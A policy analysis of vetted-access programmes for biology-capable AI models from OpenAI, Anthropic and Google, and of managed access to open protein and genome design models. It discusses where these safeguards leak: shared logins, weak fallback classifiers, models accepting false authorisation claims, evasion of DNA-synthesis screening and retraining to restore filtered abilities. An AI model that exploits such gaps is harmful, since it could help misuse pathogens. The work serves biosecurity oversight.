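Clause 1 defines the scope, and clause 2 covers the accuracy of the application. The customer guarantees that its answers are "true and correct in all respects", while the person who signs declares only that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge after reasonable checks. An organisation could therefore break the contract through an employee's honest mistake.

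The same clause requires the customer to report material changes, meaning those important enough to matter to the approval. But it also makes it a material breach to fail to report in writing that any information has changed, and in most contracts a material breach is serious enough to justify ending the agreement. The signatory also promises to report outdated information immediately. The clause gives no examples of material changes, so a busy company might report only what it considers important, although reporting every change would be safer.

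Clause 3 restricts the customer to legitimate biology research described in its approved application. OpenAI lists many possible uses, from vaccine development and genomics to regulatory work, supervised teaching and life-sciences diligence (such as examining a biology company before investing in it). The list shows what an application may include, but the customer's own description sets the limit. A company that writes "vaccine research" has far more room to change direction than one that writes "an improved seasonal flu vaccine". Applicants therefore have a reason to write broadly, and the clause restricts them only as far as OpenAI's reviewers insist on detail before approval.

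Clause 4 covers the customer's internal governance. OpenAI asks the customer to tick statements and guarantee that they will remain true. The customer needs policies on misconduct and channels for reporting it, such as protection for whistleblowers. It also needs basic controls on insider risk, such as regular access reviews, background checks where appropriate, and a division of duties so that no privileged employee controls everything alone. It must name a person who leads its monitoring of insider threats and oversees use of the programme.

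Clause 4 also requires the customer to tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected or actual unauthorised access, misuse, compromise or violation of the terms. Because suspicion is enough, a company can't wait to finish an investigation before reporting. But the clause does not specify when the 24 hours begin if someone discovers in June that a stranger used an account in April. The practical reading is that they begin when someone at the company becomes suspicious, so a company with poor monitoring may go months without having anything to report.

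Under clause 5, OpenAI may take whatever action it considers necessary to protect its services or business. It can suspend or end access without a refund, ask for more documents, or set new conditions for continued access. OpenAI can therefore act quickly, before it has proved that anyone broke the rules. The clause also gives customers a reason to hesitate before reporting a problem, because the terms include no promise of gentler treatment for those who report promptly.

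Under the indemnity in clause 6, if anyone uses the approved credentials in violation of the terms, the customer must pay what OpenAI owes to third parties, including reasonable legal fees. The clause exempts government entities that cannot legally agree to it. Its wording is not limited to the customer's employees, so it seems to cover a thief who uses a stolen password. That should encourage companies to protect their accounts, but OpenAI can recover no more than a company's assets and insurance will cover. A small biotechnology firm could pay for only a small fraction of the harm from a serious biological attack.

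Clause 7 lets OpenAI change the terms by giving reasonable notice, which can be a new version posted online. Customers accept the change by continuing to use the programme, and changes are not retroactive. OpenAI can therefore tighten or loosen its rules for every customer at once, without renegotiating each contract. An outsider who wanted to know what a customer had agreed to in a particular month would need the version from that month.

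### What OpenAI checks and what it takes on trust

The application contains facts that OpenAI can check remotely and promises about conduct that it cannot easily observe. The table lists the main requirements for GPT-Rosalind and the general-model tier.

| Subject | What OpenAI checks or reviews | What depends on the customer's word |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | Identity, with a government ID check for GPT-Rosalind | That they have obtained the necessary internal approvals |
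| The organisation | Business details and compliance screening | That the details remain correct |
| The research | Whether the use is credible and fits the organisation's mission | That staff do the research they described |
| Governance | What the customer describes, and any documents OpenAI requests | That the controls work from day to day |
| The users | Signs of misuse in account activity | That each user needs the model and keeps their login to themselves |
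| The model's answers | No routine check of how customers use them in the laboratory | That a qualified person reviews them first |

The last row refers to a condition for GPT-Rosalind-6. Infobae reports that customers must have a qualified person review the model's output before it informs experiments, publications or important decisions. The rule should catch some mistakes, but OpenAI has no obvious way to check whether the reviewer read the output carefully.

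Attestation, the customer's signed statement that something is true, still has some value. An honest laboratory may discover while filling in the form that it has no process for removing former employees, and then create one. If a laboratory lies and the truth comes out, OpenAI has clear grounds for ending the contract. But the prospect of breaching a contract will do little to deter someone who is willing to build a biological weapon. Protection against that person comes from the identity and business checks, the model's own refusals and whatever OpenAI notices in the account's activity.

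None of the published clauses gives OpenAI or an independent auditor a right to inspect the customer's premises, interview its staff or examine its internal access records. The main service agreement or the separate GPT-Rosalind terms could add one. OpenAI requires applicants for the general-model tier to be willing to provide further information for as long as they have access, and clause 5 would let it make an inspection a condition of keeping that access.

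OpenAI could therefore probably get an inspection if it wanted one badly enough. The customer could refuse, but would then lose access to the model. This is a poor substitute for routine inspection, because OpenAI would normally ask only once it suspected a problem, and a company that hid its problems well would give it no reason to ask.

### Five forms of partner drift

Partner drift occurs when an approved organisation changes so that it no longer matches what OpenAI approved. It has five forms. The organisation may start using the model for different research (purpose). The scientists and managers OpenAI considered when approving it may leave (people). Someone else may buy it (ownership). Its protection against intruders and misuse may weaken (security). It may also let outsiders use the model, directly or through a product (onward sharing).

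These changes are normal for an approved partner and don't imply wrongdoing. A successful company will hire people, start new projects and perhaps be bought. The risk is that OpenAI keeps relying on facts that are no longer true, which is most serious when it has relaxed the model's refusals because of those facts.

In the card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI commits to look for activity that does not fit the approved purpose. It also seeks to monitor unresolved security concerns, failures to maintain access controls, and material changes in the use case, the users or the "deployment pathway", which presumably means how the customer makes the model available. That covers four of the five forms, but the card does not mention a change of ownership. OpenAI may well repeat its business checks when ownership changes, but it has not committed to that in the card or the seven clauses.

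The omission matters because a new owner can cause all the other kinds of drift at once. It can replace the managers, give its own administrators control of the workspace, move the company onto a different computer network and redirect the research. The company may still keep its name and OpenAI account.

When OpenAI finds a change, it can add monitoring, ask questions, narrow the access or require the customer to fix a security problem instead of cutting the customer off. These intermediate steps make customers less afraid to report changes honestly. Explaining in the terms which changes normally lead only to an updated form would reduce that fear further.

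### Rosalind Biodefense and products for other people

Onward sharing is hardest to define when a project's purpose is to share its results. OpenAI uses its Rosalind Biodefense programme to sponsor developers of defensive tools and help them launch what they build. OpenAI said in its announcement it wanted the programme to "help create products and interventions" that strengthen society's defences. It also asks applicants to plan for wide distribution of their results.

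One of the first participants was Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which develops software to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Its function-based screening focuses on what a sequence would do, so it can catch dangerous designs that do not closely resemble anything on a list of known threats. Gary Abel, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, said it would test GPT-Rosalind in developing systems that analyse sequences and write detailed threat assessments. These systems are intended for laboratories and companies that handle biological materials, as well as Fourth Eon's own staff.

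However, OpenAI's help page limits API access to internal research tools, workflows and applications. OpenAI excludes customer-facing products and external commercial applications "at this time", and it bars customers from giving outsiders access to the model through a product, an agent or a service. A screening tool that sent each customer's DNA order to GPT-Rosalind and returned an assessment would appear to break that rule.

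The two policies are compatible if Fourth Eon uses the model only during development. Its scientists could ask GPT-Rosalind to analyse example sequences, find weaknesses in the screening software and help write better code. The company could then sell software that works without the model, so outsiders would benefit from the research without using GPT-Rosalind themselves. Abel's words about testing the model while developing a system are consistent with this arrangement but do not rule out another.

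OpenAI could also grant sponsored developers a specific exception. It invites applications from developers with an existing product that would benefit from API access, which suggests that it at least considers putting the model inside working tools. The details of such an exception would matter, because a tool that accepts only DNA sequences and returns "pass" or "review" gives an outsider much less access to the model than one that allows follow-up questions. The help page describes no such exception, and the announcement does not explain which arrangement Fourth Eon has.

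The same question applies to the other early partners, though it is less pressing. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre, combines AI with supercomputing and laboratory tests to design and evaluate treatments for emerging threats. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to build GPT-Rosalind into a protein-engineering platform that screens mutant enzymes. The work remains internal if only approved staff use the platform, but it becomes onward sharing if visiting scientists or partner institutions later get accounts, even though the software and its purpose have not changed.

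OpenAI also gave access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine development and wants to make vaccines within 100 days of identifying a new threat. CEPI is working on the 2026 Ebola outbreak in Central Africa, and the strain responsible has no licensed vaccine, according to Buntz. Such work is useful only if CEPI passes its findings on to the groups that make and test vaccines. CEPI should therefore be free to share its findings but not its login, and OpenAI's ban seems roughly right because it covers sharing model access, not results.

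### A fictional vaccine company over twelve months

In an invented example, Tarn Vaccines, a company with 60 employees, joins the general-model tier under the seven published clauses. It describes its approved use as the development of a better seasonal flu vaccine, names its head of biosafety as the insider-threat lead and gives access to 12 scientists. Everything on the form is true, and OpenAI approves the company after checking it.

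In the third month, Tarn begins a project on bird flu. Its scientists want to know which changes in the virus would let it escape the antibodies that a vaccine produces. The question is reasonable for a vaccine company, but the answer could also interest someone who wanted to defeat a vaccine. Clause 3 covers the new project because the approved application describes only seasonal flu, and clause 2 requires Tarn to update the form. OpenAI might notice the new subject if it reviewed Tarn's questions, but it might also find nothing odd about a vaccine company asking about vaccines. If Tarn had written "vaccine development" on its application, it could argue that nothing had changed.

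Two months later, the head of biosafety resigns. Removing old accounts was part of her job, and Tarn takes six weeks to replace her. During that time a scientist leaves for a competitor and keeps a working login. Clause 4 covers both the vacancy and the old login, since Tarn guaranteed a named lead and regular reviews of access. Clause 2 also applies, because the name on the form is out of date. OpenAI would probably not notice the resignation unless it tried to contact her. If the former employee used his account from a new place, the login might look unusual, and Tarn would have to report the unauthorised access within 24 hours of suspecting it. If he never logged in, OpenAI would find no sign of misuse, even though the account was still open.

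A large pharmaceutical group buys Tarn in the eighth month. It keeps the name but puts its own technology staff in charge of Tarn's workspace. None of the seven clauses mentions a sale, but clause 2 would require notice if the sale made anything on the form inaccurate, such as the information about the organisation. This is the easiest of the changes for an outsider to notice, because the buyer announces it and newspapers report it. OpenAI could find it with a simple search and repeat its business checks, but the terms don't require it to search.

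In the eleventh month, a Tarn scientist with a deadline lends her password to a statistician at an outside firm. Tarn could instead have asked OpenAI whether a contractor with a separate, named account counted as an approved user. By sharing the password, the scientist has allowed unauthorised access, which Tarn must report under clause 4. OpenAI may suspend the company under clause 5, and Tarn could have to pay under clause 6 if the statistician's use leads to a claim against OpenAI. OpenAI might notice one account active in two cities, but if the statistician worked through Tarn's own remote desktop, the connection would look normal and perhaps only the two people involved would know.

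An honest and well-organised company could deal with each of these events by emailing OpenAI. Tarn's managers would report the new project, the new biosafety lead and the sale, as well as the shared password as soon as they heard about it. But when a company reports nothing, OpenAI can't tell from that alone whether nothing has changed, the company forgot to report a change, or it chose to hide one.

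OpenAI could reduce the problem by asking customers to confirm their details at fixed intervals. The published terms require customers to report changes but set no date for renewing the whole approval. A customer could lie on a yearly form, but the form would have revealed three of Tarn's four changes without a laboratory inspection. It might also have revealed the fourth if it required a check of every account.

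Restricted access can leak at real companies as well as invented ones. The reported intrusion into Anthropic's Claude Mythos did not concern a biology programme, but it shows that people a developer has not admitted can still end up using its model.

### A programme that widened too

OpenAI's programme has also expanded since its first customers joined, from American enterprises to eligible organisations worldwide and academic laboratories. OpenAI named the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk as part of the worldwide expansion in June.

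OpenAI's three admission principles stayed much the same as it applied them to very different organisations. In April, a typical customer was a large company with its own security department and administrators. By the end of October, a customer could also be a small foreign company in a workspace that OpenAI managed, or an American university laboratory whose principal investigator decided who could log in. Checking a foreign company's business records is likely to be harder, and a professor has less time than a security department to review accounts.

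Wider access does not necessarily weaken control. OpenAI can see and manage more in its own workspace than in a customer's, and it gives academic laboratories no API access, which makes it harder for them to build the model into other software. It also created the more closely monitored Discovery tier for everyday work. Whether these measures outweigh the effect of wider access depends on how many organisations OpenAI has admitted and turned away, and its announcements do not give those numbers.

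The model an approved organisation uses can also change. In September, OpenAI promised that all eligible organisations would continue to get the latest Rosalind models. Under that promise, a reviewer who approved a laboratory for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 would in effect also have approved it for later models whose abilities nobody had yet measured. OpenAI instead offered GPT-Rosalind-6 to a limited set of organisations in the Research tier. This was a sensible departure from the promise, because an organisation that has not changed since its approval can still become a greater risk when OpenAI gives it a more capable model.

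## Anthropic's and Google's programmes for approved researchers

Anthropic released a general model in June 2026, blocked almost all biology questions to it, and has since been restoring access for selected biologists. OpenAI instead built a product for biology and looked for trustworthy customers. Anthropic's approved users get the same weights as everyone else, as OpenAI's reportedly do with GPT-Rosalind-6. But approval makes more difference to biologists using Anthropic's model, because the general version blocks so much of their subject.

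### One model, two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted users. They are the same model, but Fable has extra classifiers. These screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competitor. When a classifier fires, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers instead of Fable, and the user gets a notice of the switch. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

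A fallback is less frustrating than a refusal because the researcher still gets an answer, but it also protects less, because it withholds only what the stronger model could have added to the weaker model's answer. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of early sessions involved no fallback, but that average includes programmers and other users who never ask about biology.

Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. The company said it widened the restrictions because it was concerned that well-resourced groups would use its models for dangerous research, and because the models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, which is used to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models outperformed programs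 built specially for proteins, although Anthropic had not trained the models for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus, though Anthropic notes that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting.

Anthropic narrowed the block on 7 August. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it had been blocking harmful and dual-use requests, along with a wide safety margin of almost certainly harmless ones. It shrank the margin by rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Patients with questions about laboratory results benefited, as did students and doctors.

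Professional biologists gained much less. Fable still sent requests in fields Anthropic considered dual-use, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. To illustrate the difficulty, it cited captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the toxic parts of snake venom.

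Anthropic kept this arrangement for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives an example of what unapproved biologists miss. Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 targets, and outside laboratories found that nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. One target was a protein from the Nipah virus, so a promising step towards a treatment can involve a dangerous pathogen.

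### From guard exemptions to a separate product

The idea of letting vetted customers past the classifiers probably goes back to May 2025, when, according to IntuitionLabs, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, a package of deployment and security measures, alongside Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models lists "access controls for guard exemptions" among the protections the company applies to them, as it did to earlier models in the same risk class. A guard is a real-time classifier. An exemption relaxes or removes it for a particular customer, and the access controls are meant to stop anyone else from using that exemption.

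Few people needed an exemption while the safeguards covered only questions about weapons, but once Fable's classifiers covered most of biology, every professional biologist who wanted the strongest model needed one. Anthropic turned the exempt version into a product with its own name and programme.

Anthropic also changed its description of what approval would remove. In June, it planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for approved researchers and leave the cyber safeguards in place. By September, it was offering safeguards "designed for professional research and development activities", with all its other safeguards unchanged. The later wording implies that some biology checks remain. Keeping some would be safer than removing them all, and a drug company has little need for help with weaponisation, but Anthropic did not specify in the announcement which requests the remaining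 checks would stop.

Anthropic uses the name Mythos 5.1 in two ways in the system card for the 5.1 models. In the introduction, it means the version with relaxed safeguards for vetted users, but in the description of the tests it means a version with no safeguards. The test results are therefore good evidence of what the underlying model can do, but approved scientists may get a more restricted version.

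### Who gets Mythos for biology

Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software, rather than to biologists. It lifted only the cyber safeguards for them. On 12 June, Anthropic suspended both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Once the government approved, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations.

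Biologists had to wait longer. On 27 August, Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants in a life sciences programme it was developing with the US government. This became the Life Sciences Verification Program (LSVP). In early September it was invitation-only, according to IntuitionLabs, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. By late November, life scientists could apply through the programme for a newer version of Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Members also get versions of Opus and Sonnet with more permissive biology safeguards.

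Anthropic describes the intended users as life sciences professionals. In June, it planned to begin with a small number of researchers from organisations that study basic biology or turn laboratory findings into treatments. But its launch announcements for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 contain no admission criteria for biology. An organisation that fills in the form on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access* page will hear more if it "may be eligible". OpenAI, by contrast, has three admission principles that applicants can read before they apply.

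It is also unclear from the announcements whether government officials screen individual applicants or have only agreed to the general plan. There is a good case for involving them. In its August post, Anthropic cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a state could set up a company with real offices and scientists that would pass an ordinary business check, and an intelligence agency is more likely than an AI developer to know who is behind it.

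The disadvantage is that access then depends on political decisions as well as the laboratory's safety. The June suspension affected existing users just three days after launch. Anthropic says it is coordinating with the government on admitting foreign partners, so a careful vaccine institute abroad may have to wait for reasons unrelated to its conduct, though it could already apply for GPT-Rosalind.

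Anthropic has published a clear eligibility rule for a different offer to scientists, a Claude team plan announced on 27 August with 10,000 free or discounted seats. The plan is open to principal investigators or their equivalents at academic and non-profit research institutions, who can add members of their laboratories. But the seats do not include access to Mythos, and Anthropic said when it introduced the plan that researchers in biology and chemistry would still be limited to Opus-class models.

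Mythos users must also accept that Anthropic keeps their prompts and answers for 30 days by default. The company is introducing a system that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure instead. Until it arrives, some cyber programme customers who already have zero data retention may keep it, but the product page doesn't mention a similar exception for life scientists.

### CB-1 and CB-2

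Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then deploy weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The CB-1 threshold covers known weapons and is close to OpenAI's High level.

The CB-2 threshold concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing them. Anthropic's example is a well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The model would cross the threshold if it let the team manage without that specialist, from design through to dissemination.

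OpenAI's Critical level differs from CB-2 because a model can reach it by enabling an expert instead of replacing one. A model that made a leading specialist far more productive but could not replace one might reach Critical without reaching CB-2.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2. It had reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for the June models in its *System Card* (2026). The CB-1 finding is tentative. In the body of the September card, Anthropic writes that it is difficult to be fully confident that a model passes the threshold, and that its results show Mythos 5.1 "may" do so. It treats the model as CB-1 as a precaution.

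The automated tests for CB-1 gave mixed results. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which uses multiple-choice questions with images and on which experts averaged 0.221. In a third test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would get past DNA suppliers' screening and assemble into viruses. It met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, while Anthropic's lower level of concern requires all ten. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory.

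The decision on CB-2 relies more on human judgement. Experts tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and scored its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for insights that only a world-leading expert could offer. Reviewers found that the model rarely produced new ideas and that some of its yield and dose figures were guesses.

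One exercise gives some reason to doubt the verdict. Five teams, each with at least one PhD biologist and a specialist in language models, spent 16 hours planning how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two teams included experts in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the experts' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

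This looks rather like the substitution that CB-2 describes. However, there were only five teams, they produced a defensive plan on paper, and the experts still caught a conflict between resistance genes that the model had missed. Anthropic also does not describe any team that worked without the model, so the participants' opinions are the only evidence of how much it helped. The exercise makes the CB-2 verdict less certain but does not overturn it.

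The verdict is also less reassuring about approved users than about the public. Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward. An approved laboratory employs people who can catch these errors, so they would hinder a malicious scientist there less than they would a beginner.

Anthropic limits dual-use research biology on the 5.1 models even though it judges that they fall below the CB-2 threshold. This is sensible, given how much that judgement depends on a few experts' ratings, but it means that biologists can't use the thresholds to predict when the restrictions will ease.

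### Google's trusted testers

Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents originally built on the company's Gemini 2.0 model, in February 2025. A scientist writes a research goal, and the agents propose hypotheses, criticise and rank them, and return the best ones with suggestions for experiments. Google gave research organisations access through a Trusted Tester Program.

Trusted testing has a different purpose from trusted access, despite the similar name. A company recruits trusted testers to try a product before general release and report what works. It may prefer laboratories with interesting problems and time to give feedback, which has little to do with whether they could misuse the system. Admission gives a laboratory access to the co-scientist, but does not by itself relax the co-scientist's restrictions on answering dangerous questions.

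In the technical paper accompanying the launch, Google's researchers describe automatic safety checks inside the system. The first examines the research goal before the agents begin. Another examines each hypothesis, because a harmless goal can still lead to a dangerous idea, and the system withholds any that fail. These checks apply to what the scientist asks and what the agents produce, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI adjust their safeguards depending on the user.

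Terms from early 2025 are weak evidence of Google's access rules in late 2026. They show how the programme began, but not how Google chooses among organisations today or whether any of them now get a less restricted version.

### The same virologist at three companies

Suppose a virologist is testing an antiviral drug against a dangerous virus that has stopped growing properly in her laboratory. If she asks why, she is asking a dual-use question.

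If OpenAI has approved her institute for its Research tier, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 would probably answer in full, with no real-time blocking. GPT-Rosalind-6 would probably answer too, but it would be somewhat more likely to refuse.

At Anthropic, her institute's reputation would not help her unless she was in the LSVP. Under the September safeguards, Fable 5.1 would classify the question as life sciences research and pass it to an Opus model. She might lose little by this, because Opus 5 scored 0.55 on the Virology Capabilities Test, only three points below Mythos 5.1. The scores measure knowledge, and Opus's own safeguards might still block the answer. But if Opus does answer, the fallback keeps little of this kind of knowledge from her or from an attacker.

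The gap may be just as small in protein design. On the test that Anthropic reports for Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. A model offered as the cautious substitute can therefore outperform the previous restricted model. Restricting only the strongest model would protect a lead that lasts a few months, which may explain why the LSVP also relaxes the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet.

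Inside the LSVP, she could put her question to Mythos directly. It should answer, because troubleshooting an experiment is ordinary professional research, though Anthropic's launch announcements don't specify where the remaining biology checks begin. The vetting has to be sound, because the model can't reliably tell who is asking. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify. An approved colleague who falsely told the model that a biosafety committee had cleared a project might therefore get help that he shouldn't.

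Google's co-scientist is less suited to her problem. It develops hypotheses over a long run, so she would have to turn a practical question into a research goal, such as explaining why the virus grows poorly under certain conditions. Under the checks Google described in 2025, the system would assess that goal before starting and might reject it. Her trusted-tester status would not indicate to the system that she was a virologist with a good reason to ask.

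## Access to protein and genome design models

OpenAI and Anthropic can suspend users because they keep their models' weights private. Many developers of biological design models publish the weights, so they can't suspend users or keep a central log of what people design with the models.

In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Carter and Butchello (2026) warn that once a developer openly shares a model's code, data and weights, some version will probably remain available permanently. Users can also remove any built-in safeguards, as with stolen weights.

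Most of these models are also small enough for a modest laboratory to run. In *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, Epoch AI surveyed 1,196 models released since September 2024 and found that most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Universities produced the majority. About one model in five adapts an earlier one, and 58 build on a single family of protein models, ESM-2, and would still be in use if its developers withdrew it.

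These models are also too small to fall under rules written for chatbots. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* notes that some reporting requirements apply only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, on the theory that more computing means more risk. That theory holds fairly well for chatbots, but nobody has established that it holds for biological tools. Epoch AI finds that the supply and quality of data limit progress in biology more than computing does.

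*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes identity checks on users of design models, modelled on the rules banks follow against money laundering. It argues that filtering what the models produce suits biology badly, because software still can't reliably predict what a new sequence will do.

### AlphaFold 3, Evo 2 and ESM3

Google DeepMind first offered AlphaFold 3 as a hosted service, and anyone can use a hosted version. It later let people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation apply for the weights. Once it has shared the weights, it must rely on those users to keep to the terms.

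The affiliation rule keeps the weights from drug companies but lets a malicious researcher at a recognised university obtain them. It therefore seems designed more to protect Google's commercial interests than to prevent misuse, although Carter and Butchello say that companies often weigh both. By contrast, OpenAI gave companies access to GPT-Rosalind six months before it announced a plan for academic laboratories. Google may be moving closer to trusted access. In November 2026, Hindustan Times reported that Google DeepMind would seek to provide such access to its specialised science models through its work with the United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab.

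The Arc Institute released Evo 2's weights openly but left certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences out of its training data, so that it would perform poorly at dangerous tasks for any user. Legitimate users don't have to apply for access, but the model is less useful to scientists who study the missing viruses. Some virus design is still possible, since researchers used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design working viruses that infect *E. coli*.

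EvolutionaryScale released the weights of a smaller version of its protein model, ESM3, for academic research, after filtering some viral and pathogen data out of the training set. It offers larger versions through an API, which keeps the most capable ones under the company's control.

Leaving data out of training is a weak safeguard once a model's weights are public. Epoch AI warns that a user can restore a missing ability by training the model further on suitable data. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a July 2026 issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, adds that general AI agents may help users do this. An attacker still needs the data and some skill, so the exclusion delays misuse, but the delay gets shorter as agents improve.

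The filter may also fail without tampering. All organisms share ancestors, so a model might learn from permitted sequences some of what its developer tried to withhold. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a forum post, treats the extent of this transfer as an open question. If a model can learn nearly as much from distant organisms as it would have from the excluded viruses, removing a few viral datasets achieves little.

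### How many design models have safeguards

Very few developers report any safeguards. Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025) found safeguards on fewer than 3% of more than 360 biological models, though the most capable, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more. In Epoch AI's newer survey the share was 3.2%, but that includes frontier language models, 95% of which have safeguards. Among the other biological models, it was 1.4%.

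Epoch AI found about 34,000 candidate papers by searching academic databases and preprint servers. It used language models to discard the irrelevant ones and extract details from the rest. Staff then reviewed 72 notable biology models by hand and checked every entry that reported a safeguard. This should have caught most false reports of safeguards, but not safeguards that the language models missed or that developers never wrote down. The survey also has little information about models that drug companies keep for their own use.

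The 1.4% is about 17 models. Around two-thirds of them had safety techniques applied after the main training, and about a third had filtered training data. Only one (6%) checked requests or answers during use, whereas nearly all the frontier language models with safeguards did. A developer that releases its model for others to download and run cannot make such checks. Epoch AI did not assess whether any of the safeguards work, and it shares the details, including which models have them, only on request.

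A low percentage is not alarming in itself, because many biological models could do little harm. The Global Risk Index, by RAND Europe and the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, accounts for this by rating what the tools can do. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the index covered 57 state-of-the-art tools and rated 13 Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning each case needs a closer look. Several of the Red tools could help with tasks such as predicting mutations that let a pandemic pathogen escape immunity, and eight of the 13 were fully open source.

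The assessors chose leading tools, so the 23% rated Red does not show how risky the average university model is. But the index identifies a group small enough to consider individually, and most of the tools in it can no longer be recalled. RAND is now building an observatory to keep the ratings current, with public summaries and fuller assessments for trusted government users. It also plans a calculator that developers can use to estimate a tool's risk before release, when they can still choose how to share it.

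### NTI's tiers and the proposal to control data

Carter and Butchello propose a four-level framework in which access depends on both the danger of the tool and the form in which the user gets it. They based it on six case studies, interviews with 15 more people and a workshop in September 2025.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
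| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Learns from many proteins or genomes, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that escape existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to have it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Learns from genomes of high-risk pathogens and new laboratory data on their variants | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

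Stricter conditions for access require stricter checks. To establish that someone is identifiable and legitimate, a developer would verify an email address or phone number and an affiliation. To establish that the person has a reason to use the model, it might also hold a video call, ask for government identification or look up their publications. To confirm a specific project, it would examine funding documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans. OpenAI, by contrast, approves an organisation and lets it choose most of its users.

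Offering a tool through an API lowers the requirement by one level, because the host can watch how people use it. Even a count of each user's queries may reveal unusual use. Developers therefore have a practical reason to host a risky model instead of giving it away, since they can admit more people with fewer checks.

By these standards, Google's treatment of AlphaFold 3 resembles level 2, although the tool looks closer to the level 1 example. Evo 2 resembles the level 2 example, and the laboratory success with bacterial viruses might put it higher, because the framework treats experimental validation of new designs as an added risk. The Arc Institute's open release is therefore looser than the framework would recommend. However, NTI does not rate either model by name. Developers would assign the levels themselves, and those who want other people to use and cite their models have a reason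 to choose a low level.

In 2026, more than 100 scientists backed a call for controls at an earlier stage, on the data used to train models. The proposal, published in *Science* as *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to how much each type of data would probably add to a model's dangerous abilities. Each level has its own technical restrictions. The plan also covers sensitive data that laboratories have yet to produce. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, discusses the proposal alongside NTI's framework.

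The case for controlling data is that it is harder to replace than code or computing power. One of NTI's interviewees described a biological AI tool as a condensed form of its training data. Data controls would also strengthen filters like Evo 2's, because an attacker who wants to restore a missing ability needs the missing data. Such controls can do little about sequences that are already public, and they are subject to the same uncertainty about transfer between organisms. They look most useful for new laboratory measurements that link changes in a dangerous pathogen to their effects, because no one can reconstruct those measurements from a public genome alone.

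### What open science would lose

Biologists have practical reasons to share whole models. Reviewers need to test a paper's claims, other groups need to repeat the work, and many of them improve a model by training it further. Most journals and many funders require authors to make data and tools available, so a scientist who restricts access may struggle to publish.

Carter and Butchello reply that a developer can treat peer review and replication as legitimate reasons for access. Reviewers may need only the code to judge a new technique, and some APIs let users train a model further without receiving its weights. This answers much of the objection as long as the host keeps the service running. But if a small laboratory loses its funding and shuts the service down, nobody can repeat the work without a downloaded copy of the model.

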